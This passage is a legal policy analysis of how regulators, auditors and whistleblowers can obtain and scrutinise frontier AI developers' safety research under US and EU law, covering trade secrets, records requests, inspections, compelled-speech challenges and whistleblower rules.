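Monsanto lost partly because it had received permission to sell pesticides in return. Frontier developers need no such permission to sell a model in the United States. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court stressed that Monsanto had obtained a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, and it refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a comparable benefit. A court would have to decide whether being allowed to sell a frontier model is a benefit like Monsanto's licence or an ordinary right like selling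 raisins.

### Reporting ingredients and publishing them

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) shows how a company can win. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity. The state could then publish the lists if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking this could reduce health risks. The companies had spent millions of dollars on their recipes and guarded them closely, even having suppliers disguise their packages. Massachusetts did not dispute that publication would probably destroy the secrecy.

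The court blocked the law. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court found that the law was poorly tailored to its health purpose and that the speculative gains did not justify the enormous loss to the companies. The state had also offered them no substantial benefit in exchange, and could not make them give up their secrets as a condition of selling a legal product.

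However, the decision is a weak precedent. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) points out that the three judges split three ways. The judge who wrote the lead opinion and the dissenter agreed on the legal test but reached opposite results. The decision binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states, so judges in California, New York or Illinois could decline to follow it.

Texas had a law that required nearly the same lists, but it prohibited the state from publishing any that were trade secrets. The tobacco companies complied and never challenged it, which suggests that they objected much more to publication than to reporting, though it isn't a legal ruling. A law that made OpenAI publish every attack that works on its models would resemble the Massachusetts law. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the Texas law, because the Commerce Department could see unredacted assessments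 while the public got a redacted copy.

### Requests from the public

Once a federal agency holds a document, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received from customers using food stamps. The Supreme Court rejected lower courts' long-standing requirement of proof that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is necessary.

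The ruling makes it easier for a federal agency to collect safety research, because it can promise a developer privacy with some confidence of keeping that promise. It also makes it harder for outside scientists to check what the agency does with the research. Three justices would have kept a requirement to show genuine harm to the owner's interests, which would have made it harder for a developer to withhold a study that was merely embarrassing.

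Under a separate law, the federal Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality, because it punishes only unauthorised disclosure and Congress can authorise disclosure. The Act also does not cover state officials, who will be the first to receive reports under the state AI laws.

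Those laws limit access instead. In California, only staff with a specific need to know may read reports on internal use. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. In the final law, they justified the secrecy by saying that publishing the reports might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Their justification did not mention trade secrets.

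The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives officials more freedom to share what they receive than California's SB 53 does. New York's AI office can pass summaries of internal-use assessments to other government bodies, and it may, but need not, consider the risk to trade secrets when it does. SB 53 does not expressly let California officials share such summaries, and they must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before they pass on an incident report. New York could therefore more easily ask a better-qualified agency whether a developer's summary is plausible.

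### The European rules

The EU Trade Secrets Directive protects companies against people who unlawfully obtain, use or reveal their secrets. Under the directive, obtaining, using or revealing a secret is lawful when EU or national law requires or allows it. The directive also doesn't affect rules that require companies to disclose information to authorities or the public for reasons of public interest. A developer therefore can't use it to refuse a request for documents under Article 91 of the AI Act.

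Instead, Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect the developer's trade secrets and source code. This includes the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and any outside experts the Commission appoints to test a model. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

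A developer's best argument rests on the "strictly necessary" rule, but it can only limit how much the developer hands over. For example, the developer could offer a sample of a study's 10,000 transcripts, although a small sample can miss rare misbehaviour. The deletion rule may also complicate research review, because officials who suspect an old study after a later incident might have to request the data from the company again.

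A separate EU law, Regulation 1049/2001, lets EU citizens and residents request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in the document. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

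A journalist who asked for a developer's Model Report would probably face objections on all three grounds. The journalist could cite *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), in which the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report because the company had not shown specifically how releasing the disputed passages would harm it. But EU courts have also allowed the Commission to presume that its files in competition investigations are confidential, and they have not yet decided which approach applies to AI safety research.

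### Who decides what to black out?

For documents that a developer must publish, California and New York have almost the same redaction rule as Illinois, with the same permitted grounds, such as trade secrets and public safety. The three laws differ more in who can check the developer's decision:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the redactions? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
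| Must it give a reason? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows |
| Who else has a right to the full text? | Nobody | Nobody yet, though the AI office may consider making developers send it their frameworks | The auditor, from 2028 |
| How long must the developer keep the full text? | Five years | Five years | Five years; longer for audit reports |
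| Who can act on an unjustified redaction? | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The Attorney General; the auditor can also report it |

A developer could black out a page of a risk assessment and label it "evaluation methods: trade secret." The Attorney General could sue, arguing that the document does not comply with the law, but would first need some reason to doubt the label. None of the three laws gives the Attorney General a specific right to read the redacted page, so the state would have to use its general investigative powers or get the page during a lawsuit.

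Illinois has the best check on redactions, though perhaps by accident. Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's act contains the redaction rule, so the annual audit covers it, and the auditor can report that a redaction was unnecessary. The check is weaker because the developer redacts the auditor's report before publishing it. However, a company would look bad if it redacted criticism of its own redactions.

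The pesticide law of 1972 had a better procedure. A company marked what it considered secret, but the EPA saw the full data and judged each claim itself. If the agency disagreed and wanted to publish the material, the company could go to court before it did. A state could copy this procedure for AI if its staff could tell a valuable training method from an ordinary one.

According to JD Supra, New York's original act also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers, a ground missing from the current version, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California's vetoed SB 1047 (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*) would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was available. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer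 destroy the redacted passages after five years, even if people still use the model.

### Does every reviewer make theft more likely?

Developers can accept all this and still object that each new reader adds another way for the material to leak. Tlaie and Farrell take this risk seriously. In their account of remote testing, an attacker might trick an evaluator into giving up a password, an evaluator might store one carelessly, or a disgruntled contractor might leak what they had seen. In the most extreme case, a government might break into the evaluator's systems to steal a model's weights.

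The weights are the most valuable target, but a research review often doesn't need them. METR found the fault in Anthropic's survey from the survey and from letters to the company. Raw transcripts from a biology test are more sensitive, but a few reviewers probably add little risk at a company where many employees can already open the same files. The objection is strongest when reviewers copy dangerous material to their own computers, and developers have several ways to prevent that.

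One way to protect trade secrets is to make reviewers read the material on site. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this approach for testing models because the company keeps full control over access. They consider it unfeasible for now as a general system because governments may see foreign evaluators as intruders or spies. That problem hardly arises when an American auditor visits an American company. Reading on site does take the reviewer more time. It also takes away some of their independence, because the company can see which files they open and may guess what they suspect before they have finished.

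A ban on copying keeps the material on the developer's premises, but if the company later disputes a finding or changes the file, the reviewer has only their memory and any notes they were allowed to take as evidence. Tlaie and Farrell suggest using digital fingerprints and tamper-evident logs to show that nobody has swapped the model or data under test. The same method would let a reviewer prove which version of a study they had read without keeping a copy.

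Developers or governments can also insist that review staff pass a background check. This reduces the risk of spies and careless contractors. But it can delay a review by months, and it may exclude foreign researchers from a field that already has too few qualified people. If the developer does the vetting, it could also keep out a reviewer it finds too critical.

Liability for leaks gives reviewers a reason to be careful. Tlaie and Farrell recommend non-disclosure clauses, along with training and drills for data breaches, which financial auditors already use. A large accounting firm can insure itself against a claim, but a small nonprofit might not survive one. Its lawyers may advise it to leave out any detail the developer could call a secret, even one that shows why a study is wrong. A law could reduce this pressure by limiting liability to deliberate or reckless leaks and by letting a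 judge, rather than the developer, decide whether a disputed passage is secret.

Technical tools can help protect trade secrets, but some would defeat the purpose of a research review. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out individual records. This suits a reviewer who needs only averages, but the noise could have hidden the one missing answer among Anthropic's 16. Tlaie and Farrell consider secure enclaves, which process data in a sealed part of a computer, more promising, although in 2025 they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. An enclave that holds only transcripts and survey responses would need far less capacity, and the reviewer could still examine every record.

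## What limits do constitutions place on compelled inspection?

The US Constitution lets a regulator demand existing safety studies fairly easily. It makes unannounced visits harder, and a law that stationed a reviewer permanently inside a company would face a more serious challenge. EU law allows officials to inspect company premises if the inspection is proportionate and a court can review it. Careful drafting would avoid most of the problems in both places.

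Constitutional limits govern how the state obtains research, whereas trade-secret law mainly governs what reviewers do with it afterwards. The main American limit is the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by federal, state and local officials. A company that agrees to a review has little basis for a Fourth Amendment challenge, so OpenAI's voluntary agreements of November 2026 hardly raise the issue.

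### Demands for documents

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), an official enforcing federal wage and hour law demanded a newspaper company's records to check its compliance. The company refused, citing freedom of the press among other rights. The Supreme Court rejected that objection, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. The Court also held that the official did not need probable cause, meaning good reason to suspect a violation.

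Four years later, in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order that required salt producers to report their compliance with an earlier order. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* sets out the test that came from these cases. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

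This test is easy to meet because the agency may investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law, without suspecting a violation. A regulator with authority over safety research could therefore ask for the transcripts, code and survey responses behind a study that looked sound. A demand for "everything about safety" might fail if hundreds of people at the company work on the subject, but the regulator could then send a narrower one.

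The main obstacle at present is the first condition, that an agency can use only the powers a legislature has given it. For example, the Constitution would let California's Office of Emergency Services demand the studies behind developers' summaries, but SB 53 doesn't give it that power.

A company that objects to an agency's demand for documents can make the agency go to court. In 2002 the U.S. Department of Justice counted about 335 federal powers to make such demands, and courts enforce all of them. An article in Just Security argues that the Fourth Amendment gives "surprisingly little protection" at that stage. Its example is a person who may never learn that an agency has demanded their records from an online service. A frontier developer would at least know about a demand for its own files and could afford to contest it.

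A company cannot withhold a study on the ground that its contents would incriminate the company. The Supreme Court has denied corporations the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination since 1906. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court added that an employee who keeps company records must hand them over even if doing so would incriminate that employee. In an interview, however, a researcher may refuse to answer a question if the answer could expose them personally to prosecution. This could matter under the FRONTIER Act, which provides for prison sentences.

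### Unannounced visits

Officials who want to enter a building generally need consent or a warrant. The Supreme Court established this for routine inspections in two 1967 cases. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco tenant turned away a housing inspector, and in *See v. City of Seattle*, the owner of a locked warehouse turned away a fire inspector. The Court held that the cities could not punish either man for refusing a search without a warrant.

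But the Court also made these warrants easy to get. An inspector has to show only that the building was chosen by reasonable standards, such as its age or the time since its last inspection, not that this particular building is likely to violate the rules.

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied this to a federal regulator. An Idaho plumbing and electrical business refused to admit a workplace-safety inspector, who had no warrant because the statute didn't require one. The government argued that requiring warrants would give businesses time to hide hazards. The Court was unconvinced, partly because inspectors can get a warrant without telling the business first. A state could similarly plan to visit each large AI developer once a year at an unpredictable time, with a judge approving each visit without the company's knowledge.

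There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries, which officials may inspect without a warrant. The Supreme Court had applied it to liquor, firearms and mining before the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) extended it to junkyards that dismantle cars. Police had entered Joseph Burger's yard in Brooklyn under a state inspection law and found stolen vehicles. The Second Circuit's *Blue v. Koren* (1995) restates the three conditions that a warrantless inspection must meet:

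1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulation.
2. The inspection is necessary to further it.
3. The law serves as a substitute for a warrant, by alerting owners that inspections are likely and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows that many businesses can still avoid being classed as closely regulated, although the three dissenting justices in *Burger* predicted that "few businesses will escape such a finding". Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because hoteliers could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The majority noted that the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated, and declined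 to add hotels.

### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

Frontier AI probably does not count as closely regulated under the laws now in force. In *Patel*, hotels needed licences, paid special taxes and had to meet sanitary standards, but the majority still held that they were not closely regulated. Frontier developers need no licence to train or sell a model. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require them to publish documents.

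Regulators would have two arguments in reply. First, the *Patel* majority stressed that running a hotel, unlike dealing in guns or mining, poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare. A state could argue that frontier AI development does, citing its own legislature's findings about catastrophic risk and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Second, the rules would not fail just because they are new. In *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a fairly recent scheme because cars were relatively new. It also treated car dismantling as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York had closely regulated for many years. The comparison with the junk trade doesn't help with AI, because no state has regulated software development in that way.

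The answer could change if Congress or a state adopted licences, detailed safety rules and regular inspections. Even then, New York could not simply rely on *Burger*, because its highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992).

Legislators would do better not to depend on the exception. A statute would stand a good chance in court if it:

- specified who may enter, which premises and records they may inspect, and at what hours;
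- selected companies by a neutral plan;
- required a warrant if the company refused entry, and let officials get one in advance if they needed surprise;
- let the company take an objection to a judge before any penalty began to build up;
- made the company preserve disputed material in the meantime.

These safeguards would hinder a research review very little. Arriving unannounced helps inspectors find records that nobody mentioned, but most of the work is reading data, which takes weeks and can begin after a judge has ruled.

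### A reviewer with a permanent desk

Stationing a reviewer inside a company also raises a problem under the Fifth Amendment's rule on taking private property, which Monsanto also invoked. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), two California growers challenged a state rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the rule was a taking because it took away the owners' right to keep outsiders off their land. The growers did not have to show that the visits had caused them any loss.

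A law that ordered OpenAI to give an evaluator a desk and a badge would look similar. The evaluator might be there every working day, far more often than the organisers. California's governor has already asked experts whether the state should place an assessor inside each frontier company.

However, the Court protected ordinary inspections. A search that satisfies the Fourth Amendment is not a taking, since owners never had a right to keep out officials conducting a reasonable search. The government may also demand access in return for a benefit such as a permit, if the access has an "essential nexus" to the permit's purpose and is roughly proportionate to the impact of the permitted activity. The Court expected most health and safety inspections to pass this test.

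Nuclear power is an example of the permit route. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants and requires plant operators to give them free office space. Operators accept this because they cannot run a reactor without a licence.

Frontier developers have no equivalent licence to lose, and they would cite the raisin case to argue that permission to sell a model is not a government benefit. Congress could create a licence for training the largest models and require developers to accept a resident reviewer as a condition of holding it. A developer might reply that running software on its own computers is also an ordinary freedom, which the government can't turn into a privilege just by requiring a permit.

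The government's better argument is that the company itself creates the danger that the reviewer would be there to address. The *Cedar Point* majority noted that the union access rule had nothing to do with any risk the growers posed to the public. If a court accepted this argument, the dispute would shift to proportionality, and the state would have to explain why it needed a permanent reviewer rather than, say, monthly visits.

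A developer that won a takings claim might receive only compensation, the usual remedy. Compensation for one person's office space would be small, though the company would probably also claim for the exposure of its secrets. It is unclear whether *Cedar Point* covers a reviewer who works through a remote account, because the case concerned entry onto land.

### When a private auditor acts for the state

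The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it does not normally bind a private auditor unless the auditor is acting for the state. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and permitted tests after certain other incidents. The Supreme Court held that a railway carrying out a required test acts under government compulsion, so the Fourth Amendment applies. It reached the same conclusion about the permitted tests, because the government had removed legal barriers to them, encouraged them and wanted to share the results. The Court then upheld both kinds of test as reasonable even without warrants.

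Illinois requires its audits, so they resemble the compulsory tests. But Latham & Watkins point out that the developer retains the auditor and redacts the report before the state sees it. An auditor whom the company picks and can replace is hard to regard as a government agent. American law has also long required listed companies to hire outside accountants, and those audits have not needed warrants.

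The assessors in the FRONTIER Act would be closer to government agents, because they would hold a federal licence and report directly to the Commerce Department. California's experts have suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would also make those auditors more like government agents. So the features that make a reviewer independent of the developer may also make the reviewer subject to the Fourth Amendment.

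That would probably not make the audits unlawful, because an audit by appointment is much less intrusive than a raid. The weak point would be penalties. If a developer thought a demand for transcripts went beyond what was "reasonably necessary", *Patel* suggests that it should be able to ask a judge before risking a fine. The Illinois Act has no procedure for this, so a developer would have to refuse and wait for the Attorney General to sue, though the court would hear its objection before imposing a penalty.

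### Reports as compelled speech

Many AI laws require developers to write reports rather than admit inspectors, which can conflict with the First Amendment right not to speak. Whether such a law survives often depends on how strictly a court reviews it. For commercial speech, such as facts about a product for its buyers, the state usually must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest. Most other compelled speech laws face strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

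Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, worry supporters of AI reporting requirements. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court found that both requirements probably failed strict scrutiny because they made companies give opinions on controversial questions.

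A developer could say the same of a report on catastrophic risk. Some AI reports are confidential, such as the summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to California's disaster agency, but that may not exempt them from First Amendment review. The court in *NetChoice* applied the First Amendment to the children's assessments even though they were also confidential.

The distinction between facts and opinions is more promising. The Ninth Circuit developed it on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, comparing these figures to product warnings for investors. The court held that the state probably could not require reports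 on suppliers' and customers' emissions, or on how climate change might affect a company's business.

Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the reasoning on the last of these. Those reports required predictions about uncertain matters such as future laws and lawsuits, and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

AI safety reports contain both facts and judgements. The number of hacking exercises that a model completed is a fact about the company's product, at least as much as its emissions are a fact about its operations. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a prediction mixed with a value judgement. SB 53 reduces the problem because developers design their own assessments and summarise the results, so the state dictates the questions less closely than it did in the climate law. A disclosure is also easier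 to call commercial when the model is for sale. If only staff use the model, the report has no buyers to inform, though investors might care.

Evidence could also be a difficulty. In the climate case, the judges credited studies showing that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. AI safety reports are too new for anyone to have comparable figures, but the state could rely instead on its interest in informing customers.

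The *Sanchez* ruling is preliminary, doesn't bind courts in Illinois or New York, and wasn't unanimous. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all the emissions reporting because, in his view, information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

Under these cases, the speech objection is much weaker against a law that lets a reviewer read an existing study than against one that makes the company write a new opinion about risk, because letting someone read a study doesn't make the company say anything.

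### The lawsuits so far

No company appears to have sued over SB 53 or the Illinois Act, although the law firm Akerman anticipates constitutional challenges to the latter. The case to watch is xAI's December 2025 lawsuit over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI's two main claims are that the law takes trade secrets without compensation and that it compels speech (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

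A federal judge refused to block California's AI training disclosure law in March 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the transparency rules in SB 53, the Illinois Act and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, whose organisation filed a brief supporting the law, told Transformer that he expects California to win but worries that repeated requests to suspend AI laws could keep information from the public while models rapidly improve.

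At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

The federal government may also join such cases. The Justice Department has a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to an Attorney General's memo quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). In April, xAI sued Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination, and the department intervened two weeks later. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’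 Law* (2026) reports that the department argued that the law compelled discrimination, but it left the compelled-speech claim to xAI. Colorado has since replaced the law with a narrower one.

### The European limits

European courts developed their rules mainly in competition cases, where officials have long searched company offices. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), French inspectors had raided 56 road-building companies on the same day and taken thousands of documents. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for one's home can cover business premises, and that France had violated it because French law gave inspectors very wide powers without requiring a judge's prior warrant and with few other limits.

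The EU's own Court of Justice took account of that ruling later the same year in *Roquette Frères*. When the European Commission needs national police to help it enter a company, a national court may have to approve. That court can check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and it can ask for an explanation of the suspicion. It can't demand the Commission's file or rule on whether the inspection is necessary, which only the EU's courts can review.

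In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the EU Court of Justice also held that the Commission doesn't need a judge's permission before every inspection, provided that EU courts can fully review it afterwards. But the Commission must keep to the subject stated in its inspection decision. Before searching the German railway company's offices, it had told its inspectors about a second suspected offence that the decision did not mention. The Court annulled two later inspection decisions because they rested on what the inspectors found.

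The same approach would probably apply to the AI Office's new power to inspect AI systems. Officials inspecting ChatGPT could open a separate inquiry into a weak safety study they found by chance, but not into one their managers had sent them to find. These cases suggest that if EU lawmakers extended the power to models, they would need to define the purpose of inspections and guarantee judicial review.

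None of these cases concerns a reviewer stationed permanently at a developer. EU law would allow one only if the intrusion were proportionate, so the Commission would have to show that document requests and occasional visits would not be enough.

The leading case on written questions is *Orkem v Commission* (1989), about a suspected plastics cartel. A company must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even if these help prove that it broke the law. It does not have to give answers that would amount to admitting the breach, because the Commission must prove that itself. The AI Office could therefore ask Anthropic how many people answered its survey on automated research and how it counted a missing answer, but could not make it answer a question such as "Why did you fail to meet the state of the art?"

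## Can an employee lawfully expose flawed safety research?

An employee can lawfully report flawed safety research to the authorities if the flaw breaks a law or creates a serious enough danger, but a lot of flawed research does neither. American laws on frontier AI don't protect an employee who takes the problem to a journalist or an outside safety group.

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco runs biology tests for a large frontier developer. She finds that a scoring program marked many of a new model's correct answers as wrong, which made the model look less able to help someone make a weapon than it was. Her managers admit the mistake but use the original score to justify releasing the model. The table compares her legal position in California with what it would be if she worked in Illinois or the EU.

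| | California | Illinois, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover her? | Yes, because her job is to assess catastrophic risk | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, whatever her role |
| What must she believe? | That there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The same, or a breach of the Illinois Act | That her information is true and reveals a breach of the AI Act |
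| Whom may she tell? | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The same people, and the state emergency agency | Her employer, a national authority or the AI Office, and in some cases the public |
| What documents may she take? | The law doesn't specify | The law doesn't specify | Those she can get without committing a separate crime |
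| What is her remedy? | A lawsuit, with legal fees and fast court orders | A lawsuit under the state's general whistleblower law | A claim under national law, with the burden of proof on the employer |

### Danger or breach in California

SB 53's whistleblower rules in California's Labor Code (reproduced on FindLaw) bar a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have "reasonable cause" for her belief, so she is still protected if she is reasonably mistaken.

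She could argue that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, such a risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The scoring error shows that the company doesn't know how dangerous its model is, but it doesn't prove a danger of that size. Her case would be much stronger if she rescored the test and the model crossed the company's own danger threshold.

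The employee could instead report a violation of SB 53, which doesn't require her to estimate deaths. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and managers who know a score is wrong can hardly claim they published it in good faith. But until they publish the score or send it to the state, she may have no violation to report, unless the company has already broken a promise in its framework. This easier option may therefore be unavailable until the model is released.

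The researcher's first warning to her managers counts as a protected disclosure if she had reasonable cause. To report above them, she can use the anonymous internal channel that every large developer must provide. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any she accuses. The board could therefore learn of the error, though possibly after the release.

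An employee who reports anonymously may still be identified. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify the sender, which would be easy if only three people had ever opened the scoring program. The institute also notes that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause.

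The rules protect an employee who discloses "information" but don't mention documents. Federal trade-secret law gives her immunity if she discloses trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't entitle her to copy every file she can open. Her safest course is probably to tell the Attorney General exactly which files exist and where they are, so that the state can demand them by name.

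If the company fires her, she can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order the company to take her back while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues into silence. Such an order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, she can also recover her legal fees. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which the institute considers far too small to deter a large developer.

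Protecting the researcher doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the test. The institute warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its conduct.

### Who falls outside

A software engineer who maintains the scoring program might find the same error, but it is unclear whether she counts as a covered employee. The institute suggests the definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that the state could make up for much of the law's weakness by interpreting the law generously.

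If the engineer is not covered, California's general whistleblower law (Labor Code section 1102.5) still protects her when she reports a violation of any law, including SB 53. It does not protect a report about a danger that is legal. She could therefore report the false score once the company had published it, but probably not the risk the model posed beforehand.

Neither law covers contractors, although developers often use them to test models and attack their safeguards. SB 53 does not protect the staff of outside evaluators either. A contractor who worked full-time for one developer for years could argue in court that she was an employee. She would have better protection in New York. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules comparable to California's (Morrison Foerster, 2026), but the institute notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of danger,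 even when only one person is at risk.

San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that several early supporters of SB 53 regretted how far legislators had narrowed these protections. It argued that companies could lawfully have fired many of the insiders who had spoken out about unsafe practices, because the law didn't cover their job titles or because they had caught a problem before it did any harm. That criticism is fair for reports of danger, but less convincing for a known error in a published result, which any employee can report as a breach.

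### Illinois and Connecticut

Section 20 of the Illinois Act copies most of California's rules, including the anonymous channel and the monthly updates. The Illinois General Assembly added the state's emergency agency to the authorities that a covered employee may tell. This makes sense because the agency also receives the developer's risk summaries and could compare them with the employee's report.

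However, Section 20 lacks remedies, with no rules on legal fees, court orders or the burden of proof. The Act's penalties don't apply to retaliation, and Section 25 rules out private lawsuits for violations of the Act. A fired researcher would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which Section 20 leaves intact. That law may suit her better because, since 2025, it has protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it doesn't require a risk of 50 casualties.

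The Illinois Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but such reports come under Section 20, not Section 30. Until legislators correct this, a researcher can't be sure that the exemption covers her report.

Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 on 27 May 2026, and it takes effect in stages from 1 October, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the act protects whistleblowers as existing Connecticut law defines them, as well as employees who work on catastrophic risk and have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger.

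Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Connecticut requires developers to investigate anonymous reports of catastrophic risk and take immediate action to eliminate dangers, whereas California requires only that a company describe what it has done. But Connecticut doesn't require developers to have safety frameworks, as Morrison Foerster notes, so an employee there has fewer broken commitments to report. If the scoring error were not clearly dangerous, the researcher would have weaker legal grounds for reporting it than in California.

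### Europe protects more people

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937) to breaches of the Act. Protection from retaliation takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants, as well as a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work.

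The researcher needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. She could argue that a company which knowingly relies on a wrong score has not evaluated its model to the "state of the art", as Article 55 requires. The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, even if the conduct is not strictly unlawful. Exposing a poor study is therefore more likely to be protected in the EU than in California. The protection is less certain if the company uses the model only internally, since the Act may not apply to that model.

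An employee may report to her employer or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a model provider send the AI Office documents in any EU language. They can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which should help when a technical error takes several exchanges to explain. The AI Office opened the tool in November 2025, more than eight months before the legal protection started, and Digital Watch Observatory's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* observed that this left early users exposed to retaliation.

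The directive also protects some public disclosures, which SB 53 does not explicitly do. The researcher can go to a newspaper if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can do so immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. She isn't liable for how she obtained her documents unless she committed a separate crime, such as hacking, and she may reveal trade secrets if that is necessary to expose the breach. If she suffers retaliation after reporting, her employer must prove it had other reasons.

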